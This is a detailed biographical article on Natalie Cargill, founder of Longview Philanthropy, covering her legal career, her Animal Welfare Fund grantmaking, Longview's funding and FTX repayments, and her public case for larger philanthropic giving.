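# Natalie Cargill: from barrister to founder of Longview Philanthropy

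## Education, the bar and the move into effective altruism, to 2019

Natalie Cargill is a former London barrister who founded Longview Philanthropy in 2018. Longview advises very wealthy donors and makes grants, mainly to reduce the risks from advanced AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Her career matters to AI safety chiefly because much of the field's work depends on private donations, and a fairly small number of advisers and grantmakers influence who receives them. She also speaks on the subject, and for her Institute of Art and Ideas *Solo Talk* in May 2024 the organisers described her as an adviser on AI risk and a "researcher in the field since 2014". Her other biographies put her at the bar and the United Nations before Longview, and mention no AI research in those years.

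In England and Wales, a barrister is a lawyer who specialises in court advocacy and legal opinions. Most are self-employed and share offices and staff in a set of chambers. A philanthropic adviser helps donors decide what to fund and checks the recipients. An earlier version of Longview Philanthropy's *Natalie Cargill* page described her job as working one-on-one with philanthropists to plan and carry out their giving.

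Cargill came to this work through effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find how to help others most with a given amount of money or time. Many also accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists tend to give special weight to catastrophic risks, meaning events that could kill a large share of humanity or permanently damage its prospects.

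### Education and legal career

Most of what is public about Cargill's education and legal work comes from her own organisation. According to Longview Philanthropy's current biography, *Natalie Cargill*, she holds a double first from Oxford, which usually means first-class results in two sets of university examinations, and had the highest score across all humanities subjects at Oxford's Lincoln College. Longview does not name her degree subject or the years she studied, and it is unclear whether the ranking covered a single year's students.

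She went on to practise at Serjeants' Inn Chambers, which Longview notes was London Chambers of the Year in 2018. The biography does not include her year of call (the formal admission of a barrister), her areas of practice or how long she practised there. Neither the chambers nor the college appears to have a public page confirming these details. The Inns of Court, the four societies that call barristers to the bar, would be the natural place to check the year of call.

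Her work with the UN Human Rights Council is slightly better documented. The Institute of Art and Ideas, which organised the debate *Morality or equality?*, placed the work in Geneva and said it focused on women and girls and the Middle East. No source gives her job title or dates. Longview says she worked "with" the Council and the Institute says she worked "for" it, so it is unclear whether she was an employee. Speakers often supply their own biographies for such events, so the Institute's description is weak independent confirmation.

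The debate is an early sign of her interest in how people choose whom to help. The organisers asked whether ethics is tribal in practice, citing a figure that 82% of charitable donations in the UK go to causes close to home. Cargill's fellow speakers were the human rights campaigner Peter Tatchell and David Miller, a political theorist at Oxford. The distributor, TVF International, lists the debate as *Morality of the Tribe* and describes her as "barrister and founder of Effective Giving UK". Effective Giving was the donor-advice organisation she worked with before the Longview name came into use. Neither description is dated, but together they suggest that her legal and philanthropic careers overlapped for a while, although she may simply have kept the title of barrister after she stopped practising.

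Cargill explained her change of career in May 2024, on The TED Interview episode *How to solve the world's biggest problems with Natalie Cargill*. She recalled feeling that she was doing little to advance the rights of women and girls, and noticing that some ways of helping people work far better than others. The first remark fits her time in Geneva at least as well as her practice at the bar, given what the Institute wrote about her UN work. The second is close to the founding idea of effective altruism, that if interventions differ that much, the choice between them can matter more than the effort a person puts into any one of them.

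### A seat on the Animal Welfare Fund

Cargill's first documented grantmaking role concerned animals. EA Funds is a set of pooled donation funds in effective altruism, with managers who choose each fund's recipients. In October 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity then responsible for EA Funds, moved three of the four funds, including the Animal Welfare Fund, from single managers to teams as a pilot.

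Its chair, Lewis Bollard, had joined Coefficient Giving in 2015 as the organisation's first full-time staff member on farm animal welfare, according to its *Lewis Bollard* page. Coefficient Giving, a large US grantmaker, was known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Bollard wanted a wider range of views on the fund, partly because Open Philanthropy already dominated animal welfare funding. He also wanted more hours spent finding unusual opportunities and monitoring earlier grants.

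Bollard picked Cargill himself. He gave the other two seats to Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE), which researches and recommends animal charities, and ACE chose two of its own staff, Toni Adleberg and Jamie Spurgeon. He defended the ACE appointments when forum users objected, but gave no specific reason for choosing Cargill. Since her biographies mention no earlier work on animals, it is hard to tell why he chose her.

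The new team made its first grants at the end of the year. The managers explained in EA Funds' *December 2018* (2018) that each recommended grants, and that all four then discussed the proposals and voted on which to approve. They had considered approval voting, in which each voter marks every acceptable option and the options with the most marks win. They did not report whether they used it, or how anyone voted.

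The round came to $341,000 for 11 recipients:

- About $125,000 went to building the animal advocacy movement. Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to start new charities, received $75,000 to enlarge its seed grants. Encompass received $50,000 to hire its first staff member and make US farm animal advocacy more racially diverse.
- Another $125,000 paid for research. Rethink Priorities received $75,000, Faunalytics and Utility Farm $20,000 each, and an academic award at New York University $10,000.
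- Advocates in places the managers considered important and neglected received $70,000, divided between Poland, Ukraine and Hong Kong.
- The last $21,000 supported groups promoting meat grown from cells, in Israel and the UK.

The managers listed Charity Entrepreneurship's grant as $75,000 in the write-up's list and heading, but mistakenly called it a "proposed $50,000 grant" in the text. Only $75,000 fits the total.

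The managers acknowledged weaknesses in the grants. They called the Rethink Priorities grant a bet on the team and its strategy, because the group had little record in animal advocacy research. The Ukrainian recipient, Unique Planet, was campaigning against fur, which the manager who wrote that entry thought less important and less tractable than other farm animal issues. The manager backed it anyway because it was the only local group known to have an interest in factory farming. In Poland, they gave $30,000 to Andrzej Skowron, a photographer of factory farms, largely so that he could replace a car that was becoming unsafe to drive. Individual managers evidently drafted some of the entries, which use "I" rather than "we", but none is signed, so no grant in the round can safely be attributed to Cargill personally.

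In comments on the effective altruism forum, Cargill agreed with one user that the fund's approach was "hits based", meaning that funders accept many failed grants because a few large successes can outweigh the losses. She expected the managers to follow up on grants informally within about six months.

### The dispute over who controlled the money

The committee's membership drew criticism from the start. In October 2018 one critic of ACE argued that its research had been poor for years and that its staff should not help direct a large fund. The critic would have strongly preferred a committee of only Bollard and Cargill.

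A participant raised a different objection on 20 December 2018, when the managers of the Animal Welfare Fund took questions online. The participant wrote that ACE staff and Bollard together controlled the vast majority of funding in effective animal advocacy, and had hoped that a committee would spread that power more widely. But three of the committee's four members, all except Cargill, worked for ACE or Open Philanthropy.

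Bollard replied by quoting his response to the earlier critics. He conceded that delegating two seats to ACE had been a mistake and that he should have picked Adleberg and Spurgeon independently. He had meant to avoid choosing people who shared his own views, but now thought it was worse for donors to see the fund as an extension of ACE. He still defended both as open-minded people who had more time than he did to look for new opportunities. He expected the fund to keep favouring smaller, unusual projects over the charities that ACE already recommended. He was open to adding members but had no immediate plans to do so.

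The participant answered that this missed the point, because the request was to concentrate less funding in two organisations, and the worry would stand even if both were competent. That seems right, since the complaint was about how many separate institutions had a say, while Bollard's reply dealt with the quality and opinions of the people on the committee. Bollard had himself argued for expanding the committee partly because of Open Philanthropy's dominance, so the participant was holding the fund to a standard Bollard had set.

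In a comment replying to another user, Kevin, Cargill said that Effective Giving drew on the work of Open Philanthropy and ACE when it advised some donors. For the Animal Welfare Fund, however, she said she had done independent research and consulted advisers and researchers outside all three organisations when she shortlisted possible grants. If so, she brought the committee at least one source of proposals that did not pass through Open Philanthropy or ACE, the two dominant organisations, though she had only one of its four votes. The claim is her own, and her shortlist does not appear to be public.

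The balance shifted in mid-2019, for a different stated reason. As Deere, Gertler and Malone (2019) announced in *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)*, ACE had set up a fund of its own, and Adleberg and Spurgeon stepped down. Three people replaced them:

- Kieran Greig was an analyst at Farmed Animal Funders, a group of donors who each give more than $250,000 a year to end factory farming. He had earlier been a researcher at ACE.
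- Karolina Sarek was the senior research analyst at Charity Entrepreneurship.
- Alexandria Beck ran an international coalition against battery cages at The Humane League, an animal charity.

Bollard and Cargill remained, and the committee now had five members, one of whom worked for Open Philanthropy and none for ACE. This met much of the participant's request. Some of the new members also had ties to groups the fund supported. Sarek's employer had been among the December recipients, and in March 2019 the committee had recommended $100,000 for The Humane League UK for work with members of the coalition Beck ran.

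### The 2019 grants

The original plan was to pay out grants every November, February and June. Most rounds ran late.

| Payout date | Total | Grants | Largest grants | Named managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2018 | $341,000 | 11 | Charity Entrepreneurship and Rethink Priorities, $75,000 each | None |
| 7 March 2019 | $445,000 | 7 | The Humane League UK, $100,000 | None |
| 24 August 2019 | $440,000 | 10 | Rethink Priorities and Compassion in World Farming USA, $100,000 each | None |
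| 21 November 2019 | $415,000 | 9 | Rethink Priorities, $135,000 | Bollard, Cargill, Sarek, Beck, Greig |

The committee could only recommend grants. In EA Funds' *March 2019* (2019), the managers noted that all seven grants still had to pass a due diligence check at the Centre for Effective Altruism. That round shows the hits-based approach most clearly. The managers recommended $40,000 for Charles He, an economist and AI scientist who had built a prototype algorithm to locate egg farms in Iowa and count their hens from Google Earth data. They called the project high-risk and questioned how much the public would care about the resulting map, but thought the method might extend cheaply to large emerging countries with little data on factory farms.

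The summer round, EA Funds' *July 2019* (2019), leaned towards campaigns to free laying hens from cages, with grants in Brazil, Greece, Taiwan and South Africa. In December and March the managers had described Rethink Priorities' record in animal advocacy research as limited, but in July they cited its record of high-quality research on neglected causes and called its earlier work useful. This looks like the informal follow-up that Cargill had promised, though the managers did not credit any earlier grant with a measured improvement in animals' lives.

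The November 2019 round is the only one of the four with names attached, so it is the firmest evidence of Cargill's part in particular decisions. Bollard, Cargill and colleagues (2019) give the total as $415,000, but the grants in their opening list add up to $445,000. The difference comes from the grant to Crustacean Compassion, a volunteer group seeking legal protection for crabs and lobsters in the UK, which is $40,000 in the list but $10,000 in the explanation below. The lower figure brings the total to exactly $415,000, so the list is almost certainly wrong. A small grant also fits the stated purpose, a pilot to test whether the group could absorb more money.

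Over the four rounds, the committee approved or recommended 37 grants worth about $1.64 million. Rethink Priorities received money in every round, $390,000 in all, or nearly a quarter of the total. Wild Animal Initiative, which studies how to improve the lives of wild animals, received $200,000. Many of the recipients fit Bollard's prediction of smaller, unusual projects, but a good deal of the money went repeatedly to a few research groups.

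It is unclear when Cargill left the committee. She was no longer a member when EA Funds named a new team after an appointment process that ended in February 2021.

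## Founding Longview and her changing role there, 2018 to 2026

Cargill's seat on the Animal Welfare Fund overlapped with the start of Longview. She had already concluded that some ways of helping people work far better than others. Choosing between them is especially hard for someone with a fortune to give away, who may not know which cause to start with or whether an organisation is good or merely persuasive. According to Longview Philanthropy's *About* page, its clients range from first-time philanthropists to people who have given on a large scale for decades.

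The organisation seems to have started as Effective Giving UK, the name in TVF International's listing. In April 2019 Prism the Gift Fund (2019), a British philanthropy service, invited Cargill to a panel on whether effective altruism should guide philanthropy, and described her as the organisation's founder. The "UK" suggests a national branch of a larger organisation, and there is some later evidence for this. In *Evaluation report*, Townsend (2023) thanked a reviewer from Effective Giving for commenting on his assessment of a Longview fund, and thanked Longview's team separately. An organisation called Effective Giving was therefore still operating after Cargill's had become Longview.

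She most likely founded the British branch of Effective Giving in 2018 and later renamed it, while the rest of the organisation carried on. This is an inference. The name probably changed between April 2019 and December 2021, when Longview launched a nuclear programme under its present name.

Sam Harris may have identified himself as an early Longview client in episode 247 of his podcast. A machine-written summary of the episode on the website Summify describes Cargill as a Longview Philanthropy adviser to the Waking Up Foundation, which shares its name with Harris's meditation app. A summary of this kind is weak evidence and would need to be checked against the recording.

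### How the service works

Longview aims its tailored service at donors who give more than $1 million a year, according to its *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*. A prospective client writes to the chief executive. Depending on how much the client already knows, Longview may then offer introductions to experts, briefings on particular risks and invitation-only gatherings with other philanthropists. The *Longview Philanthropy* entry on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, also lists a series of expert-led lessons, residential summits and a tailored giving plan for donors who want to build a whole portfolio.

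Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* describes how staff look for grants in stages. They start with whole fields, and favour problems that would matter a great deal if solved, that allow quick progress and that other funders neglect. Before COVID-19, for example, they looked for projects that could speed up vaccine production. Within a field, they draw up a longlist from their own research and their network of experts, then investigate the most promising projects in two rounds.

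In the first round they ask what a grant's biggest effects would be, what would happen without it, how competent the key people are and why it might fail. In the second they resolve the open questions, settle the budget and write down concrete predictions. A project goes forward if at least two members of the team regard it as exceptional.

The donor then receives a written report with the main premises and evidence, the best case against the grant, numerical predictions and a plan for monitoring progress. A donor who approves can pay the recipient directly, perhaps through a family foundation. Donors can instead pay into one of Longview's pooled funds and let its staff choose the grants. Longview checks the recipient's governance and legal registration before the money is paid. Afterwards its staff check in regularly, compare the results with what they expected, and investigate again before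 they renew a grant.

### Who pays for the advice

Clients pay nothing for this. Longview Philanthropy says donors who believe in its mission cover its running costs, which allows it to give independent recommendations. The EA Forum entry names six of these backers: Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Martin Crowley, Tom Crowley, Likith Govindaiah, Justin Rockefeller and Rafael Albert. Rockefeller also sits on the board of Longview's US entity.

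Longview charges no fee, so it has no direct financial reason to steer a client towards a particular gift. But it depends on its backers, and Open Philanthropy funds work on many of the same risks. To protect its judgement, Longview does not let donors direct or approve its grant evaluations or its choice of focus areas. It also refuses money from companies with a direct commercial interest in its work, including frontier AI companies, and from their founders, board members and the foundations they control.

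Open Philanthropy's support has grown a great deal. In April 2022 it recommended $500,000 over two years for nuclear grantmaking by Carl Robichaud, who had previously led nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation of New York. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy General Support* lists four grants for running costs totalling about $4.02 million, a figure last revised in August 2024. This replaces the total of about $3.29 million from three grants in an earlier version of the page. A separately listed grant of £900,000 (about $1.14 million) for running costs may be one of the four.

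The largest grant, made in October 2024, was again for operating costs. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy* lists it as $15,961,273, about four times the total of the four earlier grants. The five grants total just under $20 million. It is unclear how many years the October grant was meant to cover, so it cannot safely be read as Longview's annual budget.

### The FTX money

According to EA Forum's *Longview Philanthropy*, Longview had also received $15 million by July 2022 from the Future Fund, a grantmaking programme financed with wealth from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud.

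At the time, Longview and several other projects were legally part of Effective Ventures, a pair of charities in the UK and the US. Giving What We Can's *Announcement renaming of legal entity to Effective Ventures Foundation* lists Longview among the organisations that Effective Ventures supported operationally. This arrangement mattered when the FTX bankruptcy estate set out to recover gifts, because the estate dealt with Effective Ventures.

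*FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations* (Cameron, 2023) reported that FTX had asked a Delaware bankruptcy judge to approve a settlement with the US charity for more than $22.5 million. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, reported that the UK charity returned a further $4,246,503 (quoted in *habryka's Quick takes*). These sums fit the total of $26,786,503 in Effective Ventures' *EV updates*. That total equalled everything the two charities had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

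It is harder to establish what became of Longview's $15 million. If the Future Fund paid all of it through Effective Ventures in 2022, it made up more than half of what the charities gave back. But Effective Ventures' announcement did not break down the total by project, and it is unclear how much Longview had already passed on to other organisations. Effective Ventures did say that the settlement money either came from FTX or was used with the original donor's agreement, so new gifts to Longview should not have gone towards the repayment.

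Effective Ventures also hired the law firm Mintz to investigate. Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures, or any leader of the projects it sponsored, had known about the fraud. Those leaders would have included Cargill.

After the settlement, Effective Ventures announced that it would turn its projects into independent organisations, which it expected to take one to two years. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Organizational Structure*, Longview now consists of a British not-for-profit company, Longview Inc. Ltd, and an American charity, Longview Philanthropy USA Inc. The two share a name and some programmes, but each has its own board and is responsible for its own activities. Cargill is not on either board.

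### The turn towards AI

Longview's priorities were broader in its early years. When it launched the nuclear programme in December 2021, its three core areas were existential risk reduction, institutions for future generations, and global priorities research (academic work on which problems matter most). Existential risk is roughly the most extreme form of what this account calls catastrophic risk. Existential risk reduction included AI, which later became a separate focus area alongside biosecurity and nuclear weapons.

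By November 2026 AI was Longview Philanthropy's largest programme, with ten people listed, compared with four in nuclear weapons policy. Longview had no separate biosecurity team, although it still counted biological threats among the risks it works on. The AI staff cover subjects including protecting advanced models from theft and sabotage, verifying how developers use computing power, US policy, and "digital minds" (the question of whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally).

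In August 2022, Longview launched the Emerging Challenges Fund (ECF), a pooled fund that anyone could contribute to. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give more and give effectively, helped to set it up. The Longtermism Fund (2023), as it was then called, announced grants that included $220,000 for the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center and $110,000 for research at Harvard into how AI models work internally. In 2025, the fund raised $1.5 million from 2,171 donors, an average of about $690 each, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*.

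Longview closed its Emerging Challenges Fund to new donations in 2026, with a final round still to come. The fund had granted more than $3.5 million in four years. In the closing notice, *Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund*, staff wrote that a public fund covering several causes takes sustained time and attention, and that Longview's comparative advantage is advising major donors.

The private Frontier AI Fund raised $20 million and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*. That payout is about three times what the public fund disbursed in four years. Nuclear weapons policy remains a substantial programme, though its funding falls far short of demand. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, staff received nearly 500 applications in the first round and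 awarded $5.4 million, about 8% of the $68 million in proposals they considered promising.

These figures leave out most of what clients give directly on Longview's advice. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, puts the total since 2018 at more than $140 million. But the site says the Frontier AI Fund raised $13 million, while Longview says $20 million, so the site's total is best treated as a rough guide.

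### An outside evaluation

Giving What We Can's 2023 evaluation of the Emerging Challenges Fund is the most detailed outside assessment of Longview's grantmaking. Townsend wrote it with extensive input from a colleague. He had access to internal process documents, questionnaires for grantees and an annotated list of advisers. He saw some or all of the reasoning behind six of Longview's past grants or investigations, and nearly the full case for several of the fund's own grants. For the fund's other grants, he saw only what Longview had sent to donors, which generally left out some of what its staff had considered.

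Townsend thought Longview had solid processes and that its grants were plausibly highly cost-effective. The breadth of its network surprised him. For one technical grant from the fund, staff had consulted two well-qualified independent advisers and made later payments depend on the first year's performance. For an older grant outside the fund, he could check Longview's forecasts against public information, and found that the grantee had met or exceeded them.

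Giving What We Can recommended the fund and planned to give it half the budget of its own Risks and Resilience Fund. The other half was to go to EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund, because Townsend found no justifiable reason to prefer one fund over the other for a donor's next dollar.

He also found that the investigations were uneven. Forecasts were optional, and Longview checked them only when it renewed a grant. In at least one case the staff had barely discussed how large the grant should be. Longview had no clear metric for a grant's benefits and no defined bar for funding, so its staff ranked the options informally. Townsend came to think that this might be sensible for an organisation making relatively few grants.

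Longview Philanthropy now describes a stricter routine, in which each recommendation includes numerical predictions and staff ask at every check-in how the grant has performed against expectations. Longview may have become stricter since 2023, or it may not always follow the routine it describes.

Townsend was open about the limits of the exercise:

- Giving What We Can had initiated the fund, asked Longview to manage it and written its public reports. It gave up the communications work partway through the evaluation. Both organisations also belonged to Effective Ventures at the time.
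- Two researchers had about one working week for each organisation they assessed, including planning and discussion, and no deep expertise across the field. On the technical grant they had to trust Longview and its advisers for most of the key premises.
- They saw only one case in which Longview had considered a grant thoroughly and then not funded it, so they could say little about how it rejects projects.

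The criticisms are specific enough to make the favourable view of Longview's process fairly credible, despite the conflict of interest. The evaluation is much weaker evidence about results. Townsend described checking the forecasts for only one grant, and it is unclear who selected the six cases he saw. Many of the fund's grants would have gone ahead anyway, with money from Longview's other clients or another funder, so even when those projects succeed, it is hard to say what the fund added.

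People without Townsend's access have less information about the grants. The fund's public reports left out the case against each grant. Townsend attributed this largely to his own organisation, because Longview's internal files almost always included one. The Frontier AI Fund, the part of Longview's pooled grantmaking that has grown most, is also the least visible to outsiders. Longview offers the fund's first disbursement report to prospective donors of more than $100,000.

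### From co-chief executive to founder

Some descriptions of Cargill still call her Longview's chief executive. That is out of date, probably by more than two years.

| Date of evidence | Cargill's title | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Founder of Effective Giving UK | Prism the Gift Fund |
| 2022 and 2023 | Co-CEO with Simran Dhaliwal | Giving What We Can, for Dhaliwal's title in 2023 |
| March 2026 | President & Founder, with Dhaliwal as CEO | EA Forum |
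| June 2026 | Founder & President | Longview Philanthropy |
| August to November 2026 | Founder | Longview Philanthropy |

Dhaliwal is a former Goldman Sachs research analyst. Giving What We Can still called her "co-CEO" on a page it updated after the November 2023 evaluation. By April 2024 the EA Forum entry referred to "Longview's CEO", which suggests that the shared arrangement had ended. The dates are approximate because organisations can be slow to update their pages, and there appears to be no public announcement of the change.

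The second change is easier to date. Longview still listed Cargill as president on its website in June 2026. By 11 August it had given that title to Katie Hearsum and listed Cargill separately, under the heading "Founder". Again, there seems to have been no announcement, and the reason is unknown.

Hearsum took over Cargill's title but does not seem to have taken over her work. As president, Cargill worked one-on-one with philanthropists, while Hearsum oversees operations. Alysha Glenn, the chief partnerships officer, has the position closest to Cargill's former role in the current leadership team. She works with philanthropists and runs the advisory side. Longview Philanthropy has removed the sentence about advising donors from Cargill's biography without adding any current duties. Cargill may still see some clients informally, but her present work, at Longview or elsewhere, is unclear.

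## Her public case for larger and better-chosen gifts, 2021 to 2024

Cargill's advice to clients is private, but between 2021 and 2024 she argued publicly about how much rich people should give and which problems they should choose. She first did so at length in *The Long View* (2021), a collection of eleven essays on policy, philanthropy and the long-term future that she edited with Tyler M. John. John was Longview's head of research and a doctoral student in philosophy at Rutgers University. FIRST Strategic Insight published the book in London.

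The contributors, who include philosophers, scientists and members of the House of Lords, want governments and donors to do far more for people not yet born. The philosophers Hilary Greaves, William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley make the most demanding version of the case. They give humanity a 0.1% chance of surviving for a billion years, with ten billion people living in each century, which makes the expected number of future people 100 trillion. They calculate that if £1 billion of grants cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.001%, a £10,000 donation would do as much good as saving 10,000 lives. The best charities working on present-day human needs save about four lives for the same money. The comparison depends on whether grants can reduce the risk by that much.

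Cargill wrote the opening chapter and reached a similar conclusion from history. She argues that the "moral circle", everyone whose welfare a person thinks matters for its own sake, does not widen by itself. Experiments suggest that infants already favour those who resemble them, and past societies narrowed the circle as well as widening it.

Her main example is John Howard, an eighteenth-century English landowner who had once been a prisoner of war. Howard inspected jails across the country and took his evidence to the House of Commons. Parliament passed two reform acts, but when he toured the jails again, he found them ignoring the new laws. He spent £30,000 of his own money on the campaign, about £3.5 million in today's money.

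Cargill thinks donors should learn from Howard and later campaigners against slavery and discrimination to take on very large projects, accept a high risk of failure, and work on problems that others neglect. She sees future generations as a natural next cause, because they could number in the trillions and cannot vote, trade or protest.

The history is better evidence that such campaigns can succeed than that they usually do. Cargill concedes that nobody knows how many reformers failed before Howard. She also lists rising literacy and the growth of individualism among the possible reasons campaigns have done so much better in the last three centuries. If those changes caused much of the improvement, the philanthropists deserve less credit for it.

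### The TED talk

Cargill made a simpler case at TED in Vancouver in 2023. TheTVDB, a user-edited database, dates the talk to 19 April. TED released it as a podcast, Cargill's *How to solve the world's biggest problems* (2023), on 14 September. TwinMind's *How to Solve the World's Biggest Problems* is a machine-written summary of the talk and the questions that followed, and is a reasonable guide to her topics but a poor one to her exact words.

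She opened with Norman Borlaug's wheat research. In the 1940s the Rockefeller Foundation paid about $100,000 a year towards it, and the Mexican government also took part. Borlaug's team bred wheat with much larger grains, but the plants fell over, so they bred plants with shorter, stronger stems. Global cereal production tripled within fifty years, and Borlaug won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970. Her other examples included Katharine McCormick, who paid for the development of the contraceptive pill.

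These cases show how much a well-chosen research grant can achieve. But Cargill picked them because they succeeded, so they are little evidence of what the average grant achieves.

She then proposed a thought experiment in which the richest 1% of people in the world gave 10% of their income or 2.5% of their net worth, whichever was higher. Charities would receive at least $3.5 trillion more in the first year.

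According to TwinMind, a single person with about $60,000 a year after tax belongs to this 1%. In the discussion with Anna Verghese, who runs TED's Audacious Project, Cargill accepted that people on that income could not realistically give so much. She thought people would give more if they knew more about global inequality and where to donate. TwinMind also lists Simran Dhaliwal as Longview's co-founder, although Longview calls Cargill its founder, which is another reason to check the summary against the recording.

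### Where the $3.5 trillion comes from

Readers could easily mistake the 10% for a share of wealth. *Here's what could be achieved if the 1% gave away 10%* (Beasley, 2023) has "10% of their money" in its headline, though its text correctly gives the choice between income and net worth. A tenth of the group's wealth would be more than $21 trillion.

Longview's research report sets out the sum in full. Cargill is the last of its five authors. Moorhouse, Harris and colleagues, in *What if the 1% gave 10%?*, made three estimates:

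- The top 1% of earners receive between $18 trillion and $23.8 trillion a year, so 10% of their income would be $1.8 trillion to $2.38 trillion.
- The wealthiest 1% own between $211.5 trillion and about $237 trillion, so 2.5% of their wealth would be $5.2 trillion to $5.9 trillion.
- People worldwide already give less than $1.6 trillion a year. This is an upper limit, which assumes that every country gives as generously as the US in proportion to its wealth.

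Subtracting the $1.6 trillion of existing giving from $5.2 trillion leaves $3.6 trillion, published as "at least $3.5 trillion". The subtraction is cautious because much of that existing giving comes from the other 99%.

This result depends almost entirely on the 2.5% of net worth rather than the 10% of income in the title. A tenth of the top earners' income would come to at most $2.38 trillion, well short of $3.5 trillion even before subtracting what people already give. The 2.5% is the larger amount for anyone whose wealth is more than four times their income. Someone with an income of $60,000 and $400,000 in a house and a pension would have to give $10,000, a sixth of that income. For the group as a whole, the gift would be between 22% and 33% of a year's income.

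The estimate also uses two definitions of the 1%. Moorhouse and colleagues calculate the $5.2 trillion from the wealthiest 1%, then treat it as a minimum for the top 1% of earners. These groups overlap but are not identical. The top earners cannot own more than the wealthiest 1% and probably own less, so they might give less than $5.2 trillion. The calculation works if the 1% is defined by wealth, but then the $60,000 income threshold does not show who belongs to it.

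### What the money would buy

Longview published a first set of costs with the talk, in *How to Solve the World's Biggest Problems* (2023), and revised them in the report.

| Goal | Factsheet, April 2023 ($bn) | Later report ($bn) | Period the money covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean water and sanitation for everyone | 1,030 | 1,220 | 15 years |
| Double clean energy research | 840 | 662 | Until 2050 |
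| End hunger and malnutrition | 336 | 341 | 10 years |
| Prevent the next pandemic | 300 | 297 | Mostly one-off, with 10 years of monitoring |
| End extreme poverty | 260 | 258 | One year |
| Halve factory farming | 290 | 222 | 29 years |
| Suppress tuberculosis, malaria and HIV | 228 | 219 | Up to 31 years |
| Reproductive and newborn health care | 173 | 175 | 5 years |
| Suppress neglected tropical diseases | 46 | 53 | 15 years |
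| Quadruple giving to reduce nuclear risk | 2 | 6 | Permanent endowment |
| Increase AI safety funding tenfold | 1 | 1.5 | One year |

The totals barely differ, at $3.51 trillion and $3.45 trillion. Most of the money is for programmes that last several years, and the authors assume that unspent money earns 3% a year after inflation. Only the poverty and AI costs, about $260 billion together, would recur in the second year. If the estimates were right, most of a second year's $3.5 trillion would be free for other problems.

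Some of the estimates are rougher than they look. For extreme poverty, the authors start from a Brookings Institution figure of $100 billion for perfectly targeted payments, then allow for 50% more recipients, payments 50% larger and overheads of 15%. The authors say they also adjusted for inflation, but the other steps alone produce the full $259 billion, so the true cost is probably somewhat higher.

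Moorhouse and colleagues say that the talk's $2 billion nuclear figure was the cost of doubling philanthropic funding, and that quadrupling it costs $6 billion. But Longview had described the $2 billion as enough to quadruple funding, assuming a return of 7.5% a year. That calculation works, because existing funding was about $50 million a year and 7.5% of $2 billion would add $150 million. But it doesn't allow for inflation, so the added funding would lose value over time. The more cautious return therefore seems to explain the increase to $6 billion at least as well as Moorhouse and colleagues' explanation does.

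About two-thirds of the budget would go to the present-day needs of poor people. Pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI would together receive about 9%, nearly all of it for pandemics. This is a large change of emphasis from *The Long View*, but the sums reflect what each project would cost, and a small field such as AI safety could not use hundreds of billions of dollars. The change therefore does not mean that Cargill had come to care less about future generations.

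### Choosing between problems

Cargill comes closest to setting out a test for choosing problems in her chapter in *The Long View*. She favours large, neglected problems, and wants donors to do what governments and markets cannot or will not do. Longview's grantmakers also look for quick progress, which makes the combined test whether a problem is large, solvable and neglected.

Markets may leave some needs unmet, such as the need for tuberculosis vaccines. Moorhouse and colleagues note that regulators have approved only one in more than a century, and attribute this largely to a lack of investment. Future generations are an even clearer example, since they cannot pay anyone to protect them.

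Nuclear weapons, one of the examples in the talk, easily pass two parts of the test. Within days, a nuclear war could kill as many people as the Second World War did, and crop failures could then threaten billions more. Donors spent less than $50 million on nuclear weapons policy in 2020, about 0.5% of what they spent on climate change.

It is harder to say how solvable the problem is. The authors credit the Pugwash Conferences, which philanthropists funded during the Cold War, with building some of the trust behind two arms control treaties. They do not estimate how much quadrupling current funding would reduce the chance of war, so the case that nuclear grants are needed is stronger than the case that they would work.

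The world already spends about $30 billion a year on clean energy research, so the field looks much less neglected, yet its share of the budget is more than 100 times larger. The authors accept that their plan is not the best way to spend $3.5 trillion. They chose projects that could absorb huge sums, and they say individual donors can find more cost-effective opportunities.

### Her statements on AI

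Cargill has said little about AI in these works under her own name. Amanda Askell, then a research scientist at the AI company Anthropic, wrote the chapter on AI in *The Long View*. Cargill's chapter only refers readers to it, and the introduction she wrote with John summarises Askell's argument.

If TwinMind's summary of the TED talk is right, she warned that leading laboratories were trying to build AI smarter than people at everything, and that companies did not know how their systems would behave until they released them. She also wanted pressure on the companies to slow down and potentially stop. This is the strongest position on AI that any of these sources attributes to her.

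In Longview's research report, Moorhouse and colleagues suggest funding tests for dangerous capabilities, research into how models work internally, governance work, training for new researchers, and forecasting. They do not call for a halt. They estimate that philanthropic funding for AI safety was below $150 million a year, against $50 billion to $100 billion of investment in AI. Even a tenfold increase would have brought safety funding to only 1.5% to 3% of that investment.

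The May 2024 episode of The TED Interview covered the cost of ending extreme poverty and preventing the next pandemic. TED's description also mentions money to "mitigate other risks to our planet" but does not name AI.

### Objections to her case

Longview recorded a panel discussion of the talk with Cargill, Chris Anderson, Cari Tuna, Liv Boeree and Taryn Jensen. Longview Philanthropy's *What if the 1% gave 10%?* lists the topics as strategies for giving, past successes, managing risk and advice for new donors, but does not include the panelists' arguments. Two of the panelists had ties to the talk or to Longview. Anderson runs TED and helped with the research report, and Tuna co-founded Open Philanthropy, which backs Longview. The critics quoted below write about large-scale philanthropy in general and are not replying to Cargill.

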